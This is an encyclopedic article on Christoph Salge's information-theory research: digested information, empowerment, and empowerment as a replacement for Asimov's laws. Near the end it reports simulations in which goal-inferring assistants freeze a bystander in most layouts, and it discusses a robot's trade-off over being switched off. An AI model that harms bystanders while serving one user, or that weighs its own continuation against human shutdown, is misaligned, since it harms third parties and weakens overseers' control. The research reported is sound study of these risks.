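# Christoph Salge's career and research on information theory, empowerment and games AI

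## Salge's posts, collaborators and field

Christoph Salge is a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire in England. He works on artificial intelligence, games and artificial life, a field in which researchers try to understand living things by building systems that behave like them. Much of his work is about what an agent (an animal, a robot, a character in a game) should do when nobody has given it a task. He uses tools from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon published in 1948 to find the limits of communication lines.

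Salge has argued that agents gain information by watching one another. He has also proposed that robots use people's capacity to act as a guide, instead of rules written in words. In games AI, he wants researchers to test systems on open-ended behaviour and design, where no score determines which system did best.

### Career

By 2009 Salge was writing with Daniel Polani, a professor of artificial intelligence at Hertfordshire. In *Information theoretic incentives for social interaction* (2009), they used a simple grid world to argue that an agent should watch others even when their actions have no effect on it. They followed it with a journal article, *Digested information as an information theoretic motivation for social interaction* (2011), and Salge took the same argument further in a doctoral thesis, *Information Theoretic Models of Social Interaction* (2013). Hertfordshire's repository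 entry for the thesis lists no supervisor, so the joint papers are the firm evidence of Polani's part in that work.

Salge was also a research fellow on CORBYS, an EU-funded robotics project. The job title comes from an undated notice for Salge's talk *Digested Information*. The talk covered the thesis material, so the post probably overlapped with the doctorate or came soon after it.

Salge then held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Global Fellowship, an EU grant that pays researchers to work outside Europe and then return to a European host. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it as INTERCOGAM (grant 705643, from the 2015 call for individual fellowships), with the coordinator in Hatfield, where the University of Hertfordshire is based. The project was about judging computer-generated games. The Next Web's *All Articles By Christoph Salge* lists him as a "Marie-Curie Global Fellow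 at NYU", and his 2017 paper *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* has two addresses, Hertfordshire and the Game Innovation Lab at New York University. In *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Aranha and colleagues, 2021), he gave only the Hertfordshire address.

The Adaptive Systems Research Group's *Group Members* page lists Salge as Reader (Artificial Intelligence in Games), a senior British academic rank one step below professor. The page is undated, but a paper that he and two colleagues revised in December 2025 still lists him in the group. Kerstin Dautenhahn and Chrystopher Nehaniv founded the group in 2000, and Polani now heads it.

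### The ideas his work relies on

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin in the air carries one bit of uncertainty, because one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. A fair die carries about 2.58 bits. A bent coin that comes up heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47, since anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right. The general quantity is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

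Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum is over all outcomes. Entropy is largest when every outcome is equally likely.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If someone rolls a die behind a screen and calls out only "odd" or "even", three faces remain possible. Uncertainty about the roll falls from about 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the call supplies exactly one bit. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same average amount.

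Salge uses tree rings to illustrate that information does not require an observer. The number of rings contains information about the tree's age, and would even if there were no humans to count them. He also states that the measure of information ignores meaning. It gives only an amount, so two messages with the same probabilities count the same whether they concern food or nothing at all.

Channel capacity is the most information that can pass from an input to an output, however the input is chosen. Suppose a woman leaves a coin on her windowsill each evening, heads up or tails up, and a neighbour reads it in the morning. This channel can carry one bit a night. If there is a one-in-ten chance each night that a cat turns the coin over, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. If the chance is one in two, the capacity is zero, because the morning coin no longer depends on the evening one. If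 there is no cat but the woman always chooses heads, the neighbour learns nothing, yet the capacity is still one bit because it measures what she could send rather than what she does send. This distinction matters a great deal for Salge's later work.

To apply these ideas to an agent, Salge models its interaction with the world as a perception–action loop. The world affects the agent's sensors, the sensors inform its actions, and the actions and the old state of the world together produce the next state. For example, an agent might look at a coin and turn it over only when it shows tails. If the coin is equally likely to start on heads or tails, one bit passes from sensor to action. An agent that turns the coin over every time passes no information from sensor to action, and is not "reactive" in the thesis's terms. Some versions of the model add a memory, so that the agent can act on what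 it sensed earlier.

In the model, the agent can change how it responds to its sensors, but not how the world affects those sensors or what its actions do once taken. Other agents are initially treated as part of the world, with no special label, which is why Salge could ask in the thesis what would make them worth distinguishing from rocks and walls.

Most AI systems that learn by trial and error get their reason to act from outside, as a reward for winning or finishing. Intrinsic motivation comes from the agent's own situation rather than from an external reward or task. Curiosity is the familiar example, and researchers have built artificial versions of it since the early 1990s. According to *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, a measure of intrinsic motivation should not depend on a task, and the agent should be able to compute it from its own point of view. It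 should also carry over to very different bodies with little retuning, while still reflecting which body the agent has. A drive would be of little use if it made a wheeled robot and a walking one behave identically.

### Where empowerment came from

The drive that people most associate with Salge is empowerment, which is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to what it can later sense, or roughly, how much it could make happen and notice. Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, before Salge had published with Polani. Salge's doctorate was not on empowerment, though some accounts say it was.

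They wanted a single quantity to explain drives that look unrelated, such as keeping blood sugar steady, staying healthy, making money or rising to lead a gang. All of these leave an organism more able to affect its surroundings. The psychologist Rainer Oesterreich had already argued in 1979 that people should act so that different actions lead to noticeably different results, and the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had a maxim that one should increase the number of one's choices. The 2005 work turned this idea into something a program could calculate. In early simulations, agents that sought empowerment moved to the central points of a maze, from which they could reach the most places.

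In the thesis, Salge credits the three and discusses empowerment alongside rival measures in the survey of related work. He also cites there a paper on balancing pendulums that he wrote with Cornelius Glackin and Polani in 2012, so he was publishing on empowerment before the thesis was formally finished. But the doctorate was about social interaction, and empowerment was a separate line of work that grew through his research posts.

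### Collaborators

Polani has been Salge's constant collaborator. They wrote about why agents should watch each other, then about empowerment and robots, and more recently about human skill and social norms. Their 2012 work with Glackin gave a much faster way to approximate empowerment when actions and sensor readings vary continuously, as they do on real robots. The older method for continuous cases relied on heavy random sampling.

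Christian Guckelsberger worked with Salge on a 2016 paper about how empowerment might relate to living systems. That year Guckelsberger also led work on coupled empowerment, in which an agent considers another agent's empowerment as well as its own. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) cites this work as a way to produce both supportive and hostile behaviour. By 2021 Guckelsberger was at Aalto University in Finland.

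Salge's American collaborations are mostly about games. Julian Togelius, Michael Cerny Green and Rodrigo Canaan, all at New York University, worked with him on a yearly competition for programs that build settlements in the game *Minecraft* and co-wrote the 2021 paper about it with him. At Hertfordshire, Salge has continued the games work with Victoire Hervé. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge, 2025), the most recent paper from this work, discusses how to evaluate generated game content.

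### Recent work on skill, norms and institutions

Since 2023 Salge has also published on subjects other than games and empowerment. In *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states*, Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2023) examined how skill affects people's movements. On one view skill is routine, so an expert's actions should vary little. Perceptual control theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people vary their actions as much as they need to keep what they perceive steady.

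The team asked 36 students and staff at Hertfordshire to balance a simulated pendulum upright using two keys. Each person did eight two-minute trials, one for each pendulum length from 0.2 to 0.9 metres. Shorter pendulums swing faster and are harder to balance. For each trial, the researchers calculated the entropy of the pendulum's states and of the player's key presses once the state was known. Players did better in trials with more varied actions (a rank correlation of 0.94 across all trials) and less varied states (−0.98). The link between performance and varied actions also held at every length, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.98, so easier pendulums alone can't explain it.

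The result for states is less striking than it looks, because a balanced pendulum stays in a small range of positions and speeds. Success therefore nearly guarantees low state entropy. The result for actions is more informative, but some of the correlation could come from the counting method. The researchers divided positions and speeds into 200,000 cells, and each trial supplied about 7,000 samples. A pendulum that swings wildly will visit many cells only once, and a cell with one visit shows no variety of action, however the player acted.

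The other recent papers are about how groups come to have rules. Stavros Anagnou, a doctoral student in the group, leads two of them. In *Normative Feeling* (2024), Anagnou, Polani and Salge ask how evolution could have made breaking a norm feel bad even when no one punishes it. They simulated a hundred agents eating from a shared stock that regrows by ten units a step on average. Each agent burns 0.1 units a step, so the regrowth can feed only about a hundred agents. Agents with plenty of energy reproduce, with occasional mutations, and those that run out die. Every agent has a mood that changes how much it eats, but the links between events, mood and appetite start out random.

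When the agents only competed, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood, and the population exhausted the resource and collapsed. In the other condition, agents could punish those who took more than they themselves would tolerate. The punished agent lost 0.6 units of energy and the punisher lost 0.06. These agents evolved to eat less in a bad mood. Once punishment had shaped this response, mood signals could restrain their eating without further punishment. The result needs no built-in concern for others. But it assumes that the punisher loses only a tenth as much energy as the punished agent, and the damage was the same in every run, so it is hard to know how weak the punishment could get before the effect disappeared.

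Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, take on a puzzle about starting institutions, meaning systems of rules for managing something shared, like a fishery. Joining pays once enough others have joined. Why would anyone go first? Their model has twenty agents. Each can free-ride, or contribute, or contribute and also monitor the others. The expected cost of free-riding is

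C = p × (monitors ÷ agents) × s

with p the number of checks each monitor makes and s the fine. Take the paper's values of five checks and a fine of one unit. A lone monitor makes free-riding cost a quarter of a unit on average, while contributing costs a full unit. Cheating wins until there are four monitors. Meanwhile a lone monitor with no other contributors spends half a unit on checking and gets 0.2 back, so nobody has reason to be that monitor.

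Anagnou and colleagues get around this problem by letting agents misjudge the risk of punishment. If agents overestimate it by half, the calculation above gives three monitors instead of four, and if they underestimate it by a quarter, it gives six. Even unbiased errors reduced the number of cooperators needed, which Anagnou and colleagues attribute to an asymmetry at low risks. An agent that already expects little punishment for free-riding will continue if it underestimates the fine further, but a large enough overestimate can lead it to join.

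In an earlier simulation, *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (2023), noise harmed the population yet failed to evolve away. The norms themselves were noisy in that simulation, whereas in the institutions paper the noise is in how agents see the risk of a fine. How real people judge such risks remains uncertain. Laboratory findings on how people distort probabilities vary with the task, and Anagnou and colleagues call for experiments that test those judgements in social settings.

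## The doctoral thesis on why agents watch one another

Cooperation and language are useful once a species has them, but they depend on simpler abilities, such as telling another animal apart from the scenery and attending to it. These can evolve only if each small step is useful by itself. In the thesis, Salge asks what could make the first steps useful. Game theory, a common tool for studying social behaviour, is little help because it starts from situations in which one agent's choice changes another's reward. Salge removes that link and asks whether agents that share no rewards and have no wish to communicate would still have a reason to look at each other.

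Salge argues that anyone who acts sensibly reveals information to onlookers. An animal running from a fire shows them the direction to run, which is what they most need to know, even though they can't tell whether it is fleeing a fire or a predator. The biologist Étienne Danchin and colleagues had already described such effects in animals as "inadvertent social information", and Salge wanted to measure them in bits.

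### What actions give away

The argument starts from relevant information, a concept that Polani and colleagues introduced in 2001. It is the least information about the world that an agent needs in order to act at a given level of performance:

RI(u) = min I(A;R), over all strategies p(a|r) for which Σ p(r) p(a|r) U(a,r) ≥ u

R is the state of the world, A is the action and U is the payoff. A strategy p(a|r) gives the probability of each action in each state. RI(u) is the smallest mutual information between state and action among all strategies with an average payoff of at least u.

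The amount of information an agent needs depends heavily on how well it must perform. Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with its own best action worth 1,000 points, and the states form two pairs in which the best action for one state earns 999 in the other. An agent needs two bits to always choose the best action, but with one bit it can learn which pair it is in and lose half a point on average.

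Now put food in one of four places, all equally likely, and let an agent score only by going to the right one. Choosing at random works a quarter of the time and needs no information. For anything better, a formula that Salge derives for ten locations becomes, with four:

RI(u) = 2 + u log₂ u + (1 − u) log₂((1 − u)/3)

An agent that is right 70% of the time needs at least 0.64 bits of information about where the food is, one that is right 90% of the time needs 1.37, and one that is always right needs two. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, the agent's choice must contain at least as much information about the food's location. An observer who knows the 90% agent's record and sees it go north can raise the probability of food in the north from 25% to 90%. Checking one place directly would give the observer 0.81 bits on average, which is less than watching the 90% agent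 provides but more than watching the 70% agent does.

Digested information is relevant information that an agent has taken from the world and displays in its actions. The agent can't avoid displaying it unless it acts out of sight or performs worse than it could. In *Digested Information, a Non-Semantic Motivation for Agent-Agent Interaction*, Salge adds that actions are likely to be a concentrated source of this information. An agent usually has far fewer possible actions than the world has possible states, yet its actions must contain the same relevant information. This is especially useful to an observer that can take in only a little at a time. In the thesis's example of a two-candidate election, asking voters one by one gives a bit per answer and little indication of who will win, but seeing which candidate a well-informed donor has backed may be enough to predict the winner with a single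 bit. Memory adds a further benefit, because an agent can act in one place on what it learned in another.

### An experiment with games

The argument holds only in a world where better performance takes more information. Salge uses a computer game to show how to recognise such a world. The example comes from work he and Tobias Mahlmann first published in 2010, well before the New York fellowship. They originally wanted to see whether relevant information could reveal flaws that spoil a game for its players.

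In the game, each side has three groups of creatures, and on its turn a group attacks an enemy group or, in some versions, waits. Small neural networks played against an opponent that chose at random, and an evolutionary search favoured networks that won often and used little information. In the first version of the rules, the choice of target made almost no difference, and the networks hardly ever won. In the second, some networks won more than 70% of games without using any information about the state of the game, because a player could attack the first enemy group every time. In the third, a group that had just waited could strike back at triple strength, so a player had to check before attacking. Under these rules, every network that won more than half its games used at least about 0.7 bits of information per decision.

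The method told the three games apart, but it didn't test player satisfaction, because no people played. Salge says he was measuring things that prevent fun, not fun itself. The measure also shows only how much information players use, so when good players turned out to use some information about whether their own groups could strike back, he could only guess why. The useful result for the thesis was the third type of world, because agents in the other two have no use for sensors and so no reason to watch each other.

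### Fishworld

The main simulation, Fishworld, is a square grid that wraps around at the edges, with food in one cell. An agent sees every cell up to two steps away and moves one cell per turn. Its only task is to find the food. It uses infotaxis, meaning it moves where it expects its uncertainty to fall most. Massimo Vergassola and colleagues proposed this method in 2007 and used it to reproduce the flight patterns of moths looking for mates. The agent stores the probability that the food is in each cell, sets it to zero for cells it has seen are empty, and calculates how much each of its four possible moves should reduce its uncertainty.

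On a 25 by 25 grid, infotaxis took about 76 turns on average and random wandering about 450. No lone agent could average less than 57.6 turns, because each move reveals at most five new cells. Infotaxis takes longer than this mainly because an agent sometimes ends up surrounded by cells it has already searched, and then wanders at random.

Salge next measured what an onlooker could learn, using a slightly smaller grid. Seeing an agent's position and last move gave about 0.13 bits of information about the food, compared with 0.025 bits from looking at one random cell. This is good evidence for the claim about concentration, but the total needs care because observing a random wanderer gave nearly as much (0.125 bits). The simulation stopped when an agent found the food, so an agent still moving was probably not near it, which made its position alone informative. The move itself supplied about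 two-thirds of the information from the infotaxis agent, but only a tenth of the information from the wanderer.

Agents that searched better also revealed more information through their actions. Those that could see further searched faster and revealed more, but this might only have been because they took in more information. So Salge also kept the visual range the same and tested agents that planned several moves ahead. They too searched faster and revealed more, though the improvements were smaller.

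Then he let agents learn from each other. When a social agent saw another move north, it raised its estimate of the probability of food in places where northward moves were typical, using statistics from thousands of earlier searches. Agents disappeared once they had found the food, so no agent could follow one that knew where it was. With enough other agents around, the social agents still beat the 57.6-turn limit, so they must have been getting information that their own view of the grid could not supply.

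### When watching makes things worse

When one social agent searched among agents that ignored each other, its search time fell as the population grew to about 50 agents, then rose. When all the agents were social, the turning point was about 80. Crowding can't explain the rise, because agents could share a cell and the food never ran out.

Part of the problem is specific to infotaxis. An agent surrounded by others learns from their moves that all the nearby cells are empty. It then expects no information from moving in any direction, so it wanders at random.

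The other, more general problem is that the agents used a naive Bayesian update, which treats observations as independent given the food's position. Two agents seen side by side have probably searched the same ground, so counting both moves counts the same evidence twice. Agents that copy each other make this worse. In a run with 40 social agents, watching others made an agent more certain but less correct on average. Looking directly at the cells then raised correctness by about 1.7 times as much as watching had lowered it. Even so, the agents searched faster than they would have alone. Salge suggests several possible sources of the dependence between observations but could not separate their effects.

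He built a simpler model, Treasure Hunter, to see such effects more clearly. Ten agents leave a harbour to search ten locations, one of which holds treasure. The others see where each agent goes but never what it finds, and an ignorant newcomer replaces any agent that succeeds. Agents that ignore each other go to the right place on 18% of trips. Their choices contain only 0.04 bits of information about the treasure, while visiting a location gives 0.47 bits, so actions are not a concentrated source of information here. Salge attributes this to the world having only as many states as an agent has actions.

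Watching other agents still helped. A single social agent succeeded on 30% of trips, and when all ten agents were social, they succeeded on 99%. Newcomers copied the others, so the group's behaviour still reflected the treasure's location after every agent that had found it was gone.

That result depended on the treasure staying in one place. When it had a 1% chance of moving each turn, and the agents allowed for this in their beliefs, a population of social agents succeeded only 10% of the time, no better than chance. They had fallen into an information cascade, in which each agent follows the others and its own evidence no longer affects what it does. If the treasure is fixed, an agent that finds a location empty gives it a probability of zero, and watching the others cannot raise that. If the treasure can move, the agent correctly gives the empty location a small probability, but this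 makes the agent easy to mislead. When it sees nine other agents heading there, it multiplies the small probability into a large one, and the whole group goes back.

Salge's remedy was for agents to watch one another less. He varied the chance that an agent would see any given move by another. Success rose from 18% with no watching to about 32% when agents saw 30% of moves, then fell to about 10% once they saw more than half. He then held everyone else at 30% and varied one agent's rate. That agent also did best at about 30%, so it could not gain by changing its rate alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Its choices were also most informative to others at that rate, so what was best for the agent was also most useful to the group. The 30% figure is specific to this set-up, which had ten locations and a slowly moving treasure, and Salge leaves open whether such equilibria always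 exist.

### Flocking without flocking rules

Social agents in Fishworld also seemed to travel in groups. Programmers usually produce flocking with three rules that Craig Reynolds published in 1987 for simulated birds he called boids. Each boid heads the same way as its neighbours, stays near them and avoids crowding them. Salge gave his agents none of these rules. He ran 20 agents for 100,000 steps on a 20-by-20 grid, this time with collisions, and measured the effects that the rules would normally produce.

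| Behaviour | Alignment (1 = all move the same way) | Other agents in view | Collisions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Infotaxis, ignoring others | 0.29 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Infotaxis, watching others | 0.39 | 1.68 | 0.49 |

The agents that watched each other were closer together but collided least. An agent that sees another go north infers that the food is probably north and goes that way too. It also keeps a little distance, because it can already rule out the cells around the other agent. Staying together seems to be mostly a by-product of moving the same way at the same speed, and Salge doubts that the agents would do so in a model with more directions or variable speeds. An alignment of 0.39 is also far from that of a tight flock. He presents the result as a proof of concept.

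### Limits and later work

Salge assumes that organisms maximise relevant information and process no more information than they need. He calls these assumptions pragmatic and says that proving or disproving them is beyond the scope of the thesis. In the conclusion, he lists empowerment among the options he "left unstudied". He also says that the flocking could be an artefact of the grid, and that only a test in a continuous world could settle this.

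The thesis also leaves open how agents would evolve the ability to learn from one another. The mathematics shows that the information is present in an agent's actions, but an observer has to find it and know how to read it. In the simulations, Salge gave the social agents both the ability to recognise others and the statistics for interpreting their moves, so the runs show only that these abilities help an agent that already has them. To explain how agents might acquire them, he proposes measuring how much relevant information an agent would lose if it lost one part of its sensor input. An agent that adapted its senses to this measure should come to favour inputs from other agents. None of the simulations includes that adaptation. They also leave out competition for food, which would give the watched agent a reason to hide what it knows.

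*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, a later paper on social drives that Salge co-wrote, uses transfer empowerment instead of digested information. Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. It measures how much an agent could convey to a partner, whereas digested information is what the agent's actions already reveal.

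## Empowerment as a guide for robots, and Salge's views on AI risk

The agents in the thesis had a task, usually finding food. Empowerment is meant for agents that have none. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the subject, begin with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't need to imagine their whole lives with and without it to decide. Salge and his co-authors think people value being prepared, and empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness:

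E(r) = max I(A;S | r), over all distributions p(a)

Here r is the current state of the world, A is an action or a planned series of actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. Empowerment is the channel capacity from A to S.

Without noise, each action has one outcome, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. On an open floor it can end up in five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. If a laser blocks the way north, trying to go north has the same result as staying put, which leaves four outcomes and an empowerment of 2 bits. An agent with walls on all sides has only one outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits. With noise, counting outcomes is not enough. If a gale blew the agent into one of the five cells at random whatever it did, there would still be five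 possible outcomes, but its empowerment would be zero.

The time horizon is the number of future steps included in the calculation. On an open floor, the 3,125 possible five-step action sequences lead to 61 different cells (5.93 bits). In the maze from the original 2005 work, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells).

The agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value, without carrying out these sequences. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* gives the example of a cliff. Having the option to jump might add to an agent's empowerment, but the agent won't jump if the fall would break it. If its footing is uncertain, it will stay back from the edge.

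### From grids to robots

A real robot's actions and sensor readings are continuous, and a real number can hold unlimited information, so without noise the channel capacity can be infinite. Any useful calculation has to assume some noise. The older sampling method did so, but it was too slow to run on a robot as it moved.

The faster method that Salge, Glackin and Polani published in 2012 assumes that sensor readings change in proportion to actions, with bell-curve noise on top: S = TA + Z, where T is a matrix and Z is the noise. Standard algebra then splits the problem into separate channels whose capacities add up:

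C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the strength of channel i relative to the noise, and Pᵢ is its share of a fixed power budget. The maximum is over all ways of dividing the budget. The method is fast because engineers already know how to solve this problem. But its accuracy depends on the straight-line assumption, which is poor where a small movement has a sudden effect, such as at a wall. Salge and colleagues admit that they chose this form of power limit because it makes the problem solvable, and that other limits would probably suit real robots better.

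In 2013 the three worked with Leu and others to implement empowerment on a physical robot. The robot followed a person around a room while trying to maintain its own empowerment, so it kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage that would have restricted its movement. The team had programmed it by hand to follow the person, and its model did not include the person's behaviour. The experiment therefore showed that empowerment could help a real machine avoid getting stuck, but did not test whether empowerment could protect anyone.

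In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) gave agents the ability to alter a simulated world of blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. Without being told to build anything, agents with different bodies rebuilt the world differently, in ways that suited what each body could do. When there were hazards, the agents first made sure they survived and then made more of the world accessible.

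To save time, the agents tried a random sample of action sequences and counted the different places where they ended up. This can miss places that are hard to reach. By the paper's formula, 50 samples would find nearly all of ten possible end points if they were equally likely, but only four or five if one came up 91% of the time. The agents also had a perfect model of how their actions would affect the world, which a real robot would have to learn.

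### Three measures in place of three laws

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed three forms of empowerment that a robot could try to increase instead.

| Measure | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Law it loosely matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First (protect people) |
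| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second (obey people) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (preserve itself) |

The match with the First and Third Laws is fairly intuitive, because death or breakdown reduces empowerment to zero. A robot that maximises these measures will therefore try to prevent both without a programmer having to list the dangers.

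The match with obedience is weaker. Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it and to respond consistently to what the person does. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to use these responses as a simple command language. But only the consistency of the responses counts, so a robot that always went left when someone pointed right would score as well as one that went right.

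The paper's best illustration is a simulation in which a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room. The beam doesn't harm the robot, and the robot's body can block it. Salge and Polani calculated the person's empowerment for each position the robot could take. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam and low when the robot stood right beside the person, in the way. When the robot was far off, its exact position made no difference. Blocking the beam increased the person's empowerment only when the person was close enough to cross, so nobody would need to tell the robot that someone wanted to get past.

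The map shows scores in a simple world with a good model of the person. The scores also depend on how many steps ahead the robot looks. If the laser were there to keep people away from a danger further on, a robot that looked only a few steps ahead would have the same reason to block the laser.

Salge made the practical case for empowerment in several pieces for the public. In *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans*, a University of Hertfordshire statement of 30 June 2017, he pointed out that many robots stop when they meet resistance, but stopping isn't always safe. A robot may need to clear someone's escape route or block their way into danger. In July he argued in The Conversation's *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans* that a robot guided by empowerment would generally avoid pushing people but could still push someone out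 of the way of a falling object. It would also have a reason not to lock people up for their own safety, because confinement reduces what they can do.

Salge and Polani wrote that the three measures are not "a complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior". They treated safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's assigned job.

### Rules in ordinary language

Salge and Polani wanted to avoid verbal rules because robots could not understand a word like "harm", and because the word would be ambiguous even to a robot that understood language as well as people do. Even lawyers still argue over what counts as harm.

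The point about understanding is out of date, because AI models now follow written instructions. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document in ordinary English that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

The point about ambiguity still holds. OpenAI revised the document partly because more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. But ambiguity is no longer much of a reason to replace language with empowerment, because a model that understands a rule can also consider its purpose or ask what someone meant. The empowerment formula is precise only once somebody has decided how far ahead to look, which sensors to include and whose empowerment to count. People could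 disagree about those choices as much as they disagree about "harm".

### Problems with the proposal

Salge and Polani discuss several of these choices themselves. A robot with a short horizon can predict that falling into a pit would end a person's options, but it can't account for the benefit of restricting people now to prevent damage much later, as environmental laws do. They say the mathematics doesn't limit the horizon, although long horizons would need methods that work on several timescales.

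A longer horizon can also make the measure useless. In a small maze, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from any position, so all positions score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one state to another.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and five actions over ten steps already give nearly ten million. In a November 2017 interview in Quanta Magazine, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge gave this as the main reason the team had not yet put the new proposal on a real robot. The 2013 robot had considered only its own empowerment. According to the 2017 paper, however, faster approximations were arriving, including some that use neural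 networks.

Later progress has mostly been on effective empowerment, rather than the potential empowerment that Salge and Polani use. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *The Geometry of Empowerment* with a hiker at the top of a mountain. Potential empowerment reflects the many trails the hiker could take down, while effective empowerment measures how much the hiker's actual choices determine where they end up. Researchers can now estimate effective empowerment in complex continuous settings, but Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment in such settings at scale.

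Ji and colleagues also tested a basic assumption of the 2013 survey, that empowerment would help with a wide range of goals, even ones nobody had specified yet. They proved that in worlds with a finite number of states, a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a new task, provided that the later goals have no bias in any direction. In continuous worlds the guarantee fails, and a state can have unlimited empowerment yet give almost no help with a later task. When some kinds of goal are more likely than others, it may give no help at all.

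This is a serious problem for a robot helper, because the physical world is continuous and people's goals are not evenly spread. The survey had already acknowledged that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves it with few options. People have many such goals, including sleep. If a robot's model treats sleepers as unable to act, the robot can raise someone's empowerment by waking them up.

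The choice of sensors determines what the robot will protect. If the model includes only a person's location, the robot will protect only their mobility. Salge and Polani sensibly suggest choosing sensors linked to "capabilities worth preserving", but the formula can't determine which capabilities those are, so a human designer has to decide.

It is also hard to weigh the three measures against each other. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on earth be destroyed. Asimov's laws, read strictly, would require it to sacrifice the robots. Putting human empowerment strictly first would cause a similar problem, because a robot can nearly always find some tiny way to raise it and would never get to the other measures. Adding the three together requires weights, which there is no obvious way to set.

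They answer that human empowerment alone might be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead. Losing all robots would leave people with much less help in future, so the robot would accept the scratch. This is a conjecture, and it relies on long horizons, over which empowerment is hard to compute and every option can score the same.

In one of the paper's simulations, the robot switches off whenever a person comes too close. Near the person, its own empowerment therefore falls, while transfer empowerment rises because the person can stop it. Salge and Polani observe that both changes happen in exactly the same area. Whether the robot stays close enough for the person to switch it off depends on which measure is weighted more heavily.

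### Assistants trained to empower people

Researchers have since trained AI assistants on versions of human empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, worked on coding assistants, which often start with a useful suggestion and then carry on into code the programmer doesn't want. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop. Starting from a random point in an existing program, it picks the longest continuation for which

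−log p(continuation | text so far) < η

where p is a language model's estimate of how likely the continuation is and η is a threshold. The assistant then learns to produce that continuation. The reasoning is that predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write it and leave the real decisions to the person.

In tests on 554 programming problems, with a second language model standing in for the programmer, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try an Empower assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

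The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Each person accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the other assistant. People may have liked being interrupted less. The simulated tests are better evidence that ending a suggestion in the right place matters, because assistants with a fixed length limit solved fewer problems in those tests.

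The link to empowerment is also loose. The method measures how unpredictable the next piece of code is, which only sets an upper limit on how much that code affects the outcome. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. All the experiments used competition problems, so it is unclear how well the method would work on ordinary software.

In both studies of coding, there was only one person to help. A robot in a hospital or an office would have several. The 2013 survey described simulations in which one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* leaves this problem for later. Its calculations use fixed plans, so they can't include people reacting to each other along the way.

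In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested the problem in simulations. An assistant helps one user on a five-by-five grid while a bystander pursues their own goals, and boxes can block either of them. One type of assistant tried to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and the other tried to work out the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random, using 100 layouts for each row of their table.

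| What the assistant could do | Raising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander might get in the way. Those that raised the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, probably because their calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random. Empowerment was therefore the safer objective when the assistant was powerful, but it still left the bystander worse off in more than a quarter of layouts.

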